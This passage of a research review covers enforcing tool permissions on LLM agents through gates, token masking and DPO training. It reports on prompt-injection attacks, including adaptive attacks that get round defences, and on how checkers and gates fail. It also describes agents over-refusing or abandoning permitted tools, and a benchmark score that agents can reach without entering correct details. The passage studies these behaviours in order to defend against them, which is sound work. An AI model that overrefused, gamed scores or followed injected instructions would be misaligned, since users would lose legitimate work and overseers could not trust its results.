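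The labeller doesn't handle rules about what an agent writes to people. Mentor controls only tool calls and can't ensure that the agent's messages are correct, so Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks that require conversation with a person.

### Masking tokens instead of actions

For models whose token probabilities are available, Mentor can also apply a mask while the model is writing a call. It changes the probability p of each possible next token like this:

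- p becomes 0 if the token is masked.
- p becomes p + ηb if the token continues a progressing call.
- p stays the same for any other token.

The software then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The constant η sets the strength of the boost and was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter b starts at 1 and rises with each step in which the agent does not make the progressing call.

At the start of the travel task, both booking tools are unsafe and `check_distance` is progressing. Suppose the model would begin a booking tool's name with probability 0.7, `check_distance` with 0.2 and another, harmless tool with 0.1. The mask reduces the booking tools' probability to 0, and the boost raises that of `check_distance` to 0.7. After rescaling, the model starts to write `check_distance` with probability 0.875 and the harmless tool with 0.125.

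Tool names often share their first tokens. If the agent may book a train but not a flight, masking "book" would block both, so Mentor masks a token only when every name that could follow is unsafe. For arguments, it masks only tokens that would complete a value it has already identified as unsafe. This works for values like "business" and "economy", but a long free-text argument has no such list of values to mask.

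Masking each argument separately also misses forbidden combinations. Suppose the assistant may pay Anna up to 40 euros and the landlord up to 600. "Anna" and "600" are each allowed, so the masks would permit a forbidden payment of 600 euros to Anna. Mentor therefore checks the complete call again before running it.

Anand and colleagues compared masking with written advice on the bank and healthcare tasks of another benchmark, AgentOrca. The table shows how often each agent passed all five runs. AgentOrca has its own checks, so Mentor's rules don't determine the score.

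| Agent | Bank, no shield | Bank, advice | Bank, masking | Healthcare, no shield | Healthcare, advice | Healthcare, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 76% | 43% | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 80% | 63% | 23% | 92% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33% | 80% | 67% | 15% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 92% | 90% |

Written advice worked better than masking for every agent here. But on *MANTRA*, Llama 3.1 often ignored the advice, and masking raised its results from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. In one task, it had to check an inventory before giving food to a patient with low magnesium. When it was given written advice, it kept attempting the blocked call and never checked. Masking prevented it from writing that call, so it checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

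Advice helped stronger agents less consistently. With it, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34% to 61% on *MANTRA*'s airline tasks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 23% to 26% on *MANTRA*'s shop tasks, well within the margin of error. Mentor also did not always beat simpler guards. On one set of office tasks, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 79% of single runs with Mentor's advice and 84% with AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules and keyword-based labels.

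Neither Kamath and colleagues nor Anand and colleagues trained the acting agent. The events that Mentor extracts could supply a training signal that doesn't depend on wording, but labelling errors would become errors in the reward. If a mask stops the agent from writing a forbidden call during training, the agent never receives a penalty for that call and may well write it once the mask is removed.

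### Judging the result

A checker can also handle equivalent commands by ignoring the command and looking at what changed. If a rule protects a file, the checker can compare the file's contents before and after each call. It will find the loss whether the agent deleted, overwrote or replaced the file, so rejecting that result covers every command that leads to it.

Training suits this method because the environment can be simulated and reset. Shang and colleagues already use the recorded results of calls to help label training data. They also note that a call can run successfully and still break the policy, so the result needs to be checked against the rule as well as for errors.

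In the patient-intake tasks of the benchmark SOP-Bench, an agent can be scored as successful even if it enters the wrong details. The agent must look up details such as a patient's insurance status and then pass them to a registration tool. The simulated tool ignores what the agent enters and always returns the correct stored answer, and the benchmark scores only that answer. Among runs scored as successful, Anand and colleagues found registrations that did not match the lookups in 68% of Qwen3-8B's runs and 48% of Llama 3.1's. Training on this score would teach a model to ignore whether the details are correct.

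Even an accurate simulation doesn't reveal some violations. Reading a confidential file doesn't change the simulated state. An agent that changes a booking correctly but without authenticating the customer produces the same database as one that follows the procedure. A checker that looks only at the end of a run also misses forbidden changes that the agent later reversed, and it can't tell which call to penalize. Comparing the state after every call solves both of these problems but takes more computing time.

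For the banking rule, a simulated bank could check after each action whether money had reached anyone the user didn't name. The same check would apply to payments made through `send_money`, a shell or a browser. In a live account, the check would find a forbidden payment only after the money had gone.

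## When the agent learns to avoid a tool instead of learning the rule

A low violation rate can mean that the agent has learned which payments the rule allows, or that it has stopped making payments altogether. In the second case, called avoidance, the agent obeys the rule by no longer using the tool, even where the rule permits it. Complete avoidance is easy to see, as in Yu's airline agent, which stopped changing records, or in agents that do nothing after training on penalties alone. Partial avoidance is harder to notice because an agent can stop using one tool while its average scores improve.

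### Telling avoidance from obedience

The simplest test for avoidance is to measure success on tasks that need a guarded tool, meaning one that a rule restricts. An agent that has stopped making payments can still complete the many benchmark tasks that only require reading. Yu therefore reports success separately for write tasks, whose correct solution changes something, such as a balance or a calendar.

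For each tool, the checker counts denied and permitted calls per 100 trajectories. Both counts fall if the agent avoids the tool, but if it has learned the rule, denied calls should fall while permitted calls hold steady.

Yu's 41 matched contexts remove the differences between tasks, so only the target of the call decides whether the rule allows it. A stricter design keeps the call identical and changes only the permission. In an example from *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026), two requests are for the same camera stream and the same recipient, and only the resident's consent differs. The paper explains that tests need both kinds of request because, if a condition holds in every test case, the scores can't show whether an agent checks it or ignores it. Likewise, if every test case is forbidden, the scores can't show whether an agent knows the rule or just never uses the tool.

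Scoring each pair as a unit makes avoidance visible. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, define selective correctness for a pair as:

C = (1 − D)A

D is 1 if the prohibited use goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. A is 1 if the authorised use succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that never pays has D = 0 and A = 0, so it scores 0. An agent that pays everyone has D = 1 and also scores 0. Scoring each case separately is less strict, since an agent that always gives the same answer gets 50% of evenly balanced cases right but 0% of pairs (*ResidualAuth*, 2026).

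### Which tools the trained agent gave up

The table breaks down the results for Yu's Qwen3-8B on the held-out AgentDojo tasks under attack, before and after DPO on pairs that the gate chose. The figures come from one training run.

| | Banking | Travel | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with a violation | 37.8% → 0% | 45.2% → 0% | 34.8% → 14.1% |
| All tasks completed | 40.0% → 40.0% | 33.3% → 16.7% | 34.8% → 46.0% |
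| Write tasks completed | 25.0% → 25.0% | 64.3% → 0% | 12.9% → 23.7% |

After training, the agent committed no violations on travel or banking tasks, but on travel it also stopped completing write tasks. This loss doesn't show in the average over all three groups because a gain on workspace tasks offset it. Overall success on write tasks was 21.5% before training and 21.1% after, averaged over three runs.

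The travel result comes from only two write tasks, each tested with seven planted instructions. The untrained model completed 9 of the 14 runs and the trained model completed none. Both tasks require creating a calendar event, and the trained model never called `create_calendar_event` on any travel task. Denied calls to that tool fell from 21.4 to 0 per 100 trajectories, and permitted calls from 16.7 to 0.

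Denied `send_money` calls similarly fell from 91.1 to 0 per 100 banking trajectories, and permitted ones fell from 24.4 to 2.2, or from 11 payments to 1 across the 45 test trajectories. But success on banking write tasks did not change. Yu's count of permitted payments includes injected ones to payees already in the account's history, because the gate allows those, and losing them is an improvement. The published figures do not show how many of the 11 payments the user wanted, so the count alone can't show how much of the change is avoidance.

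Training did not make the agent avoid making changes in general. No rule restricts `create_file` or `append_to_file`, and the agent called them almost as often after training as before. Calls per 100 workspace trajectories fell from 8.4 to 8.0 for `create_file` and from 9.0 to 8.0 for `append_to_file`.

The matched contexts give a mixed picture. The table shows what each model did in its next turn.

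| Model | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8 (19.5%) | 23 (56.1%) | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO on calls the gate denied | 10 (24.4%) | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO on failures without violations | 9 (22.0%) | 18 (43.9%) | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6 (14.6%) | 8 (19.5%) | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO on calls the gate denied | 10 (24.4%) | 0 | 31 |

The larger model mostly replaced forbidden calls with no call. Forbidden calls disappeared and permitted calls rose slightly, as expected if the agent had learned the rule, but the number of contexts in which the larger model made neither call tripled. The small rise in permitted calls also occurred in the control whose rejected examples contained no violations.

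For payments and emails, the trained 8B model had learned to separate permitted targets from forbidden ones, at least in these contexts. All ten of its permitted calls used `send_money`, `schedule_transaction` or `send_email`. It avoided the other two tools, never booking a hotel or creating a calendar event even when the target was permitted.

The test limits this conclusion in two ways. Its contexts come from training tasks, and 13 of the 41 also appear in the 8B model's rejected examples. Reassuringly, the 4B model also made no forbidden calls, even though none of the contexts appear in its rejected examples. The test also covers only one turn, so "neither" may include cases where the agent would have made the permitted call later.

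### Why the training data needs both kinds of use

If every example of `send_money` in the training pairs is a forbidden payment to a stranger, the data fit "never call `send_money`" as well as they fit the real rule. To teach the difference between permitted and forbidden uses, training must include both for each guarded tool. Yu calls this coverage and checked it by counting permitted uses in the violation-free trajectories among 3,345 training attempts.

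| Tool | Permitted uses in training attempts | Permitted calls per 100 test trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| `create_file` (workspace, no rule) | 81 | 8.4 → 8.0 |
| `create_calendar_event` (travel) | 25 | 16.7 → 0 |
| `send_email` (travel) | 3 | 0 → 0 |
| `send_money` (banking) | 0 | 24.4 → 2.2 |

The absence of permitted `send_money` calls could explain why payments nearly vanished on the test tasks. But permitted examples are not enough to keep a tool in use, since the agent abandoned the calendar tool despite 25 permitted uses. One possible reason is that the model saw fewer than 25, since the count covers 994 attempts that Yu recorded with the gate on and did not use for the original training pairs. The counts also fit the results in the matched contexts poorly, because the model made permitted payments there but created no calendar events.

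Yu tried to correct the imbalance by rebuilding the pairs from the larger set of attempts. For each tool, he capped rejected examples at twice the number of permitted uses. Travel emails, for example, had 3 permitted uses and 120 denials, so the cap was 6 rejected examples. The new set had 107 pairs, close to the original 113.

The retrained model completed 43.9% of all tasks, with violations in 11.0% of trajectories and no successful attacks. Most of the gain was on workspace tasks, where completion reached 51.8%. Completion of travel tasks stayed at 16.7%, and the agent still completed no travel write tasks. Reducing the number of rejected examples was not enough to get the agent to use the calendar tool again. Adding more examples of permitted uses, especially ones that resemble the forbidden uses, seems more promising, but Yu did not test this.

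### How a mistaken rule teaches avoidance

A checker that refuses legitimate calls removes examples needed for coverage. Yu traced the 26 mistaken refusals among his 71 successful but "violating" training trajectories to particular rules. The banking rule `recipient_unknown` refused payment of a bill stored in a file. A workspace rule refused three tasks in which the user asked for a calendar event or a shared file without specifying the title, participants or file identifier.

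The banking mistake had a large effect because that bill was the only training task in which the agent used `send_money` successfully. When one rule blocked the payment, no examples of the tool's correct use remained.

In Yu's method, these mistakes only removed good examples, and training never marked a correct payment as wrong. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each denied call would penalize the agent for such a payment.

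The same mistakes distort the evaluation. In one of the two travel write tasks, the user asks the agent to "add an event". That request contains none of the words the gate's predicate checks for, so the gate blocks the event. With the gate on, even the untrained model's success on travel write tasks fell from 64.3% to 21.4%. An agent that avoids the calendar would look more compliant on this task than one that does what the user asked.

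Yu found these errors with his pre-training check, which replays the untrained model's runs through the gate and looks for refused changes that the user requested. He trained on the rules without fixing them, so the benefit of fixing them first hasn't been measured. If the gate was off during the recording, the check starts with the successful runs. The check is easier on recordings without planted instructions, because the user probably requested any change made in a successful run. The same recordings can supply the coverage counts, so looking for both problems together takes little work.

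### A penalty that did not lead to avoidance

Penalising violations does not always teach an agent to avoid a tool. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on workplace tasks where breaking a rule gets more work done. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs and may send a limited number of requests to an outside service. Requests over the limit produce more real output and a higher task reward. The penalised version of the reward subtracts 1 if the agent breaks any requirement during the run.

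Shen then tested the agent on pairs with the same jobs and scoring but different allowances. An agent that had learned to avoid the service would leave the larger allowance unused.

| | Untrained | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small allowance: broke a requirement | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Small allowance: completed the task with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
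| Larger allowance: lawfully used the extra requests | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Larger allowance: average work done (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The agent trained with the penalty broke fewer requirements and used its legitimate permission more often than the untrained model. In one pair, it sent 9 requests under the small allowance and 17 under the larger one, with no violations, and its work score rose from 0.708 to 1.

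Shen's task design probably helped. Before using a task, Shen ran a reference solution to confirm that the agent could reach the goal without breaking a requirement. Yu's banking data contained no such solution for the bill. Shen's checks are also part of the program that runs each task, not translated from a written policy, so a translation error could not make them block legitimate work. The task reward rises with the amount of work done, so the agent loses reward whenever it leaves permitted requests unused.

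The penalty also has to be large enough. Shen shows that the best permitted strategy becomes the best overall only if:

λ > best reward with a violation − best reward without one

If an agent could earn 1.0 by breaking the rule and 0.7 by keeping it, any penalty above 0.3 would make keeping the rule more rewarding. The formula describes the ideal strategy, but training may not find it, as the remaining 8.3% of violations show.

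Shen and Yu are hard to compare because the two studies used different models, training methods and tasks. A limit on the number of requests may also be easier to learn than a rule about whom the user named. Still, Shen shows that a small model can learn to restrict its use of a tool without giving the tool up.

### Over-refusal in other agents

Over-refusal is the wider problem of an agent declining work it is permitted to do. It is easily confused with incompetence, since both leave the task unfinished. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, count a failure as over-refusal only if a safe action that could still lead to success was available and the agent refused it, avoided it or stopped. They built matched versions of each task, including one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but is unauthorised.

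GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks, compared with 37.1% for the standard version, so inability explains little of the standard version's low completion rate. But the uncensored version's safety score on the unauthorised tasks was 66.4%, down from 97.4%. Language models simulated the tools and scored the runs. The unauthorised tasks were derived from harmful requests, so the results reflect caution about harm more than obedience to a deployer's rules.

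Yang and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to rewrite an agent's reasoning just before it acts. The training examples included unsafe plans that the model had to redirect, mistaken refusals that it had to replace with plans to do the task, and sound plans that it had to leave unchanged. Across ten agents, completion of risky-looking authorised tasks rose by 18.2 percentage points on average, and safety on the unauthorised ones rose by 5.4. This supports training on both kinds of error, although the agents' own weights stayed fixed.

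Training on refusals alone has less predictable effects. In a pilot in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests in text, using data with no tool calls. On harmless requests, three models still made 94.9% to 99.0% of their calls, but Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool. Each result comes from one run.

An agent can also do less useful work because it fails at tasks it attempts. In a test from *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.61 on harmless tasks when trained with explicit safety checks and 0.42 when trained without them. The version trained without the checks refused less often but did worse on the tasks it attempted. An evaluation therefore needs to record refusals and missing calls separately from failed attempts.

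### Training agents to ask

When permission is unclear, the agent can ask the user. In the banking task with the bill, it could avoid both an unauthorised payment and an unpaid bill by asking, "The account number comes from a file. Should I pay it?" Here the agent is asking for permission, whereas with "Which Anna do you mean?" it would be asking for a missing fact.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats these as separate responses, alongside acting and refusing. Ten models first judged proposed actions and then received the same scenarios as tasks with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when it had to act, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models decided almost perfectly when a written policy determined the answer, so the difficulty lies in cases that no explicit rule settles. Three annotators often chose different responses in those cases, so a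 developer would struggle to label training data for them.

Several training methods reward agents for asking questions, though mostly about missing facts. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user and admitting it can't help. Its method, TRUST, gives 3 points for the right choice, 2 for a wrong choice of a similar kind (such as asking when the model should have admitted it can't help) and 1 for any other choice. It then scales the points down when the model is not clearly more confident in correct decisions than in wrong ones.

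| | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of decisions | 69.4% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| Hallucinated tool calls | 41.5% | 5.7% | 17.8% |
| False direct answers | 17.1% | 24.8% | 5.1% |

Ordinary GRPO nearly eliminated hallucinated tool calls but made the model more likely to answer directly when it should not. This resembles avoidance, and the rate of hallucinated calls alone would not have revealed it. TRUST made more hallucinated calls than ordinary GRPO but had the best overall accuracy.

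Agents can also learn to avoid asking. In one GRPO run in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the agent stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or three. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) makes this less likely by giving each clarifying question its own reward. Like Li and Shi's credits for compliant actions, however, these rewards provide no signal if none of the sampled attempts contains the rewarded behaviour.

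*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying permission. The researchers left the agent unchanged and trained a controller to decide whether it should act, gather information or hand over to a person. To create the controller's training data, they took 1,036 decision points, tried every available option at each and recorded whether the task succeeded, the interaction cost and whether an irreversible error followed.

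In a training scenario from *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), a client asks a consultant for one free hour of extra work. In one version the consultant may approve up to two hours, and in the other none. The consultant should approve the hour in the first version and refer the client to the agency lead in the second, so an agent that always approves or always refers gets one version wrong.

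In their confirmation training, Sha and colleagues directly rewarded the agent for asking permission, but not when the question was unnecessary. Otherwise, an agent could satisfy a confirmation rule by asking before every payment, which would leave most of the work to the user. For the banking rule, a developer could combine these ideas in sets of three similar tasks. In the first, the user names the account, and the agent earns the reward by paying. In the second, the user mentions a bill whose account number appears only in a file, and the agent earns the reward by asking. In the third, a planted instruction requests a payment the user never mentioned, and the agent earns the reward by ignoring it.

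## Whether the training carries over to new rules, tools and attacks

An agent in use will meet situations that its training did not include. In the banking example, these could be new in four ways:

- The task is new but the rule is the same, as when the user asks to pay a landlord instead of Anna.
- The tool has a new name, such as `transfer_funds` instead of `send_money`.
- The rule is new, such as a requirement to confirm any payment above 500 euros.
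- The attack has new wording, as when the planted request claims to come from the bank.

Most of the evidence concerns new tasks under familiar rules. Yu's main result comes from user tasks left out of training, but the gate's rules and the attackers' goals were the same as in training. For their simulated tasks, Li and Shi likewise tested agents on new instances from the same pool. These tests show that the agents did not just memorise individual tasks.

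### New attack wording

AgentDojo's attacks insert the attacker's goal into a fixed text called a template. Yu trained Qwen3-8B on attacks that used one template, `important_instructions`, then tested it on held-out tasks with another, `tool_knowledge`. The figures come from one training run, with the gate off.

| Model | Trajectories with a violation | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
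|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.7% | 14.3% | 34.4% |
| DPO on calls the gate denied | 11.0% | 1.2% | 38.6% |
| DPO on failures without violations | 33.2% | 10.9% | 42.0% |

The same trained model broke a rule in 9.2% of trajectories with the familiar template, so the new wording made little difference. The training had evidently done more than teach the model to resist one phrase. However, Yu tested only the attacker goals used in training.

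Fixed templates are also easier to resist than an attacker who rewords requests after seeing how the agent responds. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two kinds of attack on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the second model that Yu trained. Defences that did well against fixed templates, including the training-based Meta-SecAlign, let up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence, found a similar gap with PIGuard, an injection classifier. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed.

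Training can carry over to new attacks better than this. *CoDeL* (2026) trains a defence against attacks that evolve along with it. When the defence was trained on AgentDojo and not adapted further, 8.1% of the adaptive attacks in AutoDojo succeeded against it, compared with 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign. On ASPI, another such collection, the rates were 12.4% and 17.5%. Both collections build on AgentDojo, so they test new attacks in a familiar setting.

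An attack can also fail because the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on another training-based defence, tried a tool that optimises injections against a particular model. For most combinations of model and defence, none of the tool's attempts earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly does not count these failures as evidence of robustness.

Yu tested only fixed attack templates. His model might resist adaptive attacks better than one trained to recognise suspicious text, because rewording an attack doesn't change which accounts the user named. But that depends on the model having learned the rule about accounts, and no experiment has tested the model against an adaptive attacker.

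### A group of tasks left out of training

In a harder test, Yu trained the agent only on banking and travel tasks, then tested it on workspace tasks, which involve email, calendars and files. Violations fell from 34.8% of trajectories to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% for a model also trained on workspace tasks. Successful attacks fell from 5.2% to 0.6%, and completed tasks rose from 34.8% to 42.9%.

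The workspace rules were only partly new. The four rules are built from three predicates, two of which also appear in the travel rules. One of the shared predicates tests whether the user named the target of the call, and the other tests whether the user requested a change. The third predicate, which blocks an email containing a link the user did not supply, appears only in workspace. Workspace and travel also share two tools, `send_email` and `create_calendar_event`. The table shows the share of workspace trajectories with a violation on each tool, before and after training on banking and travel.

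| Tool | Also in the training tasks? | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_calendar_event` | Yes | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| `send_email` | Yes | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| `delete_email` | No | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| `delete_file` | No | 3.9% | 8.3% |

Most of the improvement was on the shared tools. Violations disappeared on one of the two tools found only in workspace and roughly doubled on the other, though both rates started from only a few trajectories.

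The email result could also have come from the model learning to stop sending email, since permitted emails were very rare in the travel training attempts. The workspace test could not detect this, because even the untrained model sent no permitted emails there.

Each figure comes from one training run, so a difference of several points may be noise. With SFT alone, the violation rate on workspace tasks was 28.8% when training excluded those tasks and 34.8% when training included them, and there is no obvious reason why relevant training data would make compliance worse. The fall from 34.8% to 16.7% is much larger than that difference, but the gap between 16.7% and 14.1% is too small to interpret.

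Yu claims that the training transfers measurably, but not that the agent grasps policy in general. The agent seems to have learned to tend not to act on targets the user did not name, a restriction that all three groups of rules share. The experiment does not show whether it would follow a different kind of rule, such as a spending limit. Liu and colleagues' experiments with policy documents give some reason to doubt that it would, because their fine-tuned models often kept applying the old policy after new instructions had replaced it.

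### New procedures and renamed tools

Elkoussy and Perez tested how a model trained on their compliance reward handled several kinds of novelty. The prompt for each task gives a procedure, so a new procedure is a new rule that the agent has to read and apply. These rules mostly require steps in a certain order, whereas a permission rule often forbids a step that would help with the task.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct before and after training. The last three rows split the full benchmark by how closely its procedures resemble those used in training. The run counts in these three rows are calculated from the benchmark's design.

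| Test | Runs | Correct answers | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained procedures with new numbers | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.56 → 0.85 |
| The same, some with extra calls at the start or end | 100 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 0.62 → 0.77 |
| Two procedures left out of training | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| Trained procedures with renamed tools | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.56 → 0.78 |
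| – Training included a simplified version | 120 | 30.0% → 73.3% | 0.62 → 0.88 |
| – Training included some of the same parts | 210 | 4.2% → 49.5% | 0.53 → 0.72 |
| – Training included no counterpart | 30 | 13.3% → 46.7% | 0.61 → 0.72 |

The two procedures left out of training were only partly new. One repeats a call until a running total reaches a target, and the other chooses between two tools based on an earlier result. Both use the training tools, and the training data contained short loops and many choices of this kind. The gain of 38.5 points therefore shows that the model could recombine familiar steps.

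For the test with renamed tools, the researchers replaced generic names such as `tool_a` with realistic ones such as `verify_checksum`, and changed the arguments and constraints to match. Each tool still did the same arithmetic. The model clearly did not depend on the old names, but the test does not show that it could use a tool with different effects. A banking agent, for example, has to work out from more than their names that `schedule_transaction` and `send_money` do similar things and so need similar rules.

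The most novel tasks were the 30 runs with no counterpart in training. In these runs, the agent explores a branching network from a starting point, using two tools absent from the training data. Correct answers rose from 4 to 14. Elkoussy and Perez consider this their strongest evidence for a transferable skill, but all 30 runs use the same procedure.

On the full benchmark, the untrained model averaged 50.5 tool calls per run and the trained model 9.1. The untrained model often cycled through the tools without making progress, and each cycle could break more ordering constraints, so part of the gain in compliance comes from ending these cycles. Run lengths hardly changed on the four smaller tests, so the gains there are better evidence that the model learned to put steps in the right order.

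Training also made the model worse at one training procedure, which had a small nested loop. Correct answers fell from 6 of 7 to 1 of 7, and the compliance score fell from 0.96 to 0.56. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the untrained model had satisfied the constraints with very short runs that skipped the inner loop. That could explain the high compliance score before training, but it doesn't explain how the model got six answers right.

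The experiment used one small model and artificial tools that return integers, with no misleading text or faulty results. It supports the claim that training a model on some procedures can help it follow others. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agent will respect a prohibition when breaking it would be convenient.

### When the teacher is also the examiner

In Yu's experiments, the same gate selected the rejected trajectories and counted the violations afterwards, so its mistakes affect both training and testing. For example, the gate allows an injected payment to a known payee, so training does not discourage that payment and the test does not count it as a violation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, makes the general point that a benchmark score does not show whether the training reward was sound.

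AgentDojo's record of successful attacks provides a partial outside check. Successful attacks and violations both fell under the new template and on the workspace tasks. But Yu and colleagues wrote the travel and workspace policies, and the predicates behind them, with AgentDojo's attack goals in mind. Although the workspace tasks were new to the model, the checker's designers already knew them. Elkoussy and Perez measure correct answers separately from compliance, although their training reward included both.

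A more convincing test would separate the two roles:

1. One team trains the agent with its own checker.
2. A second team, which has not seen that checker or the training data, writes new policies and a new checker. Some of the policies use conditions absent from training, such as spending limits or deadlines.
3. The agent receives each new policy in its prompt and attempts matched tasks, in which the same call is permitted in one version and forbidden in the other.
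4. An adaptive attacker tries to make the agent break the new rules.
5. People read a sample of the trajectories to find violations that the new checker misses.

The untrained model would have to take the same test, since it may already follow some new rules when it can read them. No one appears to have published such a test for tool permissions.

The nearest equivalent is *IH-Challenge*, which concerns a different kind of rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to prioritize system prompt instructions over conflicting ones from users or tools. The model trained on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, graded by short programs. The researchers then tested it on tasks from other sources, many of them graded by language models, and had people attack it. Its robustness against the human attackers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

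That test used different tasks and attacks, and often a different evaluator. However, it mostly measured whether the model's text obeyed the higher-priority instruction, not whether its tool calls followed a permission rule. Some of the outside tests were also OpenAI's own.

Mishra and colleagues propose rerunning their trained auditor after developers fix an agent, to check whether the fix worked. So far, though, more than 90% of the calls it got the flight-booking agent to make were searches, which left many booking rules untested, including some of the most serious.

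Disagreement between two checkers is useful for finding errors, but someone has to investigate which of them is right. Sankar and colleagues audited 88 runs that a language-model judge had flagged even though LeanGuard, their formally verified gate, had allowed every call. In some runs, the judge had ignored reliable evidence, as with 18 roaming activations allowed because the customer's phone was abroad. In others, the judge had applied requirements that were not in the formal policy, or the gate had relied on a faulty record of the customer's consent.

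### Whether to keep the gate after training

These uncertainties matter most when a developer decides whether a trained agent still needs a gate. The table gives Yu's results from one training run of Qwen3-8B, tested on held-out AgentDojo tasks under attack. The third column shows how often the gate intervened when it was on.

| Model | Tasks completed, gate off → on | Trajectories with an intervention | Successful attacks, gate off → on |
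|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.5% → 32.2% | 39.2% | 12.4% → 0% |
| SFT on successes without violations | 41.0% → 37.8% | 29.1% | 5.2% → 0% |
| The same, then DPO on denied calls | 40.0% → 36.0% | 8.8% | 0.4% → 0% |
| The same SFT, then DPO on failures without violations | 40.1% → 39.5% | 31.8% | 6.9% → 0.4% |

The main argument for keeping the gate is that training only makes forbidden calls less likely. After DPO on denied calls, the agent without a gate still broke a rule in 23 of 250 trajectories. Only one attack succeeded, but a real attacker can plant many requests and needs only one to work. At a success rate of 0.4%, an attacker who made 250 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

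A gate can guarantee that no call it recognises as forbidden will run, provided every call passes through it and the facts it relies on are correct. This guarantee holds for new models and new attacks without retraining. When Yu and colleagues put their airline gate in front of Llama 3.3 70B, violations fell from 86.9% of record-changing calls to 7.1%. The remaining violations broke handwritten reference rules that the compiled gate did not fully enforce.

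Gates also seem to withstand adaptive attacks better than defences inside the model do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with rules that a language model writes for each task. An average of 25.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, compared with 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of adaptive attacks with it. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which adaptive attacks raised success rates against defences inside the model from near zero to over 90%, but calls the comparison suggestive because it tested only one handwritten adaptive attack.

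A gate on tool calls cannot stop harm done in the agent's reply, such as dangerous medical advice. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks of this kind still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with LeanGuard, and in 41.0% without it. Preventing them requires training or a separate check on the text.

The argument against a gate is that it makes the agent less useful, and training did not solve this problem in Yu's experiment. The gate reduced completed tasks by 3.3 percentage points before training and by 4.0 after DPO on denied calls, even though it intervened less than a quarter as often after training. A small number of interventions can still reduce task completion if many of them block legitimate work.

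The effect on task completion depends heavily on the rules. Yu and colleagues found that, on banking tasks without attacks, completion fell to 70.8% with their own gate and to 62.5% with Progent. Under attack, their gate raised completion slightly, from 64.9% to 67.4%, while Progent lowered it to 52.1%.

A gate can also make a capable agent less accurate. When Elkoussy and Perez added a gate that warned about violations, Gemma 4 31B's correct answers rose from 50.8% to 91.1%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 94.4% to 71.1%. They also warn that stopping an agent partway through a transaction can leave the system in an inconsistent state. An agent trained to propose fewer forbidden calls should be stopped less often, so the training is useful even when a gate will catch the calls.

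Latency is a weaker objection to gates that use fixed rules. Yu says that a gate permanently adds latency, but Yu and colleagues report that each of its decisions takes microseconds. A language-model verifier they tested for comparison made airline conversations take 74% longer on average. With a fast gate, most of the delay probably comes from the agent's retries. The warnings in Elkoussy and Perez's test led DeepSeek-V4-Flash to make about 6 extra calls per run and Gemma 4 26B about 10. Training should reduce such retries, although Yu did not measure the time saved.

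The figures support using both the gate and the training where a forbidden call could do serious harm. With the gate on, no attacks succeeded against either the untrained agent or the one trained on denied calls, but the trained agent completed 36.0% of tasks, compared with 32.2% for the untrained one. Removing the gate from the trained agent would raise completion to 40.0%, but would let its remaining forbidden calls run.

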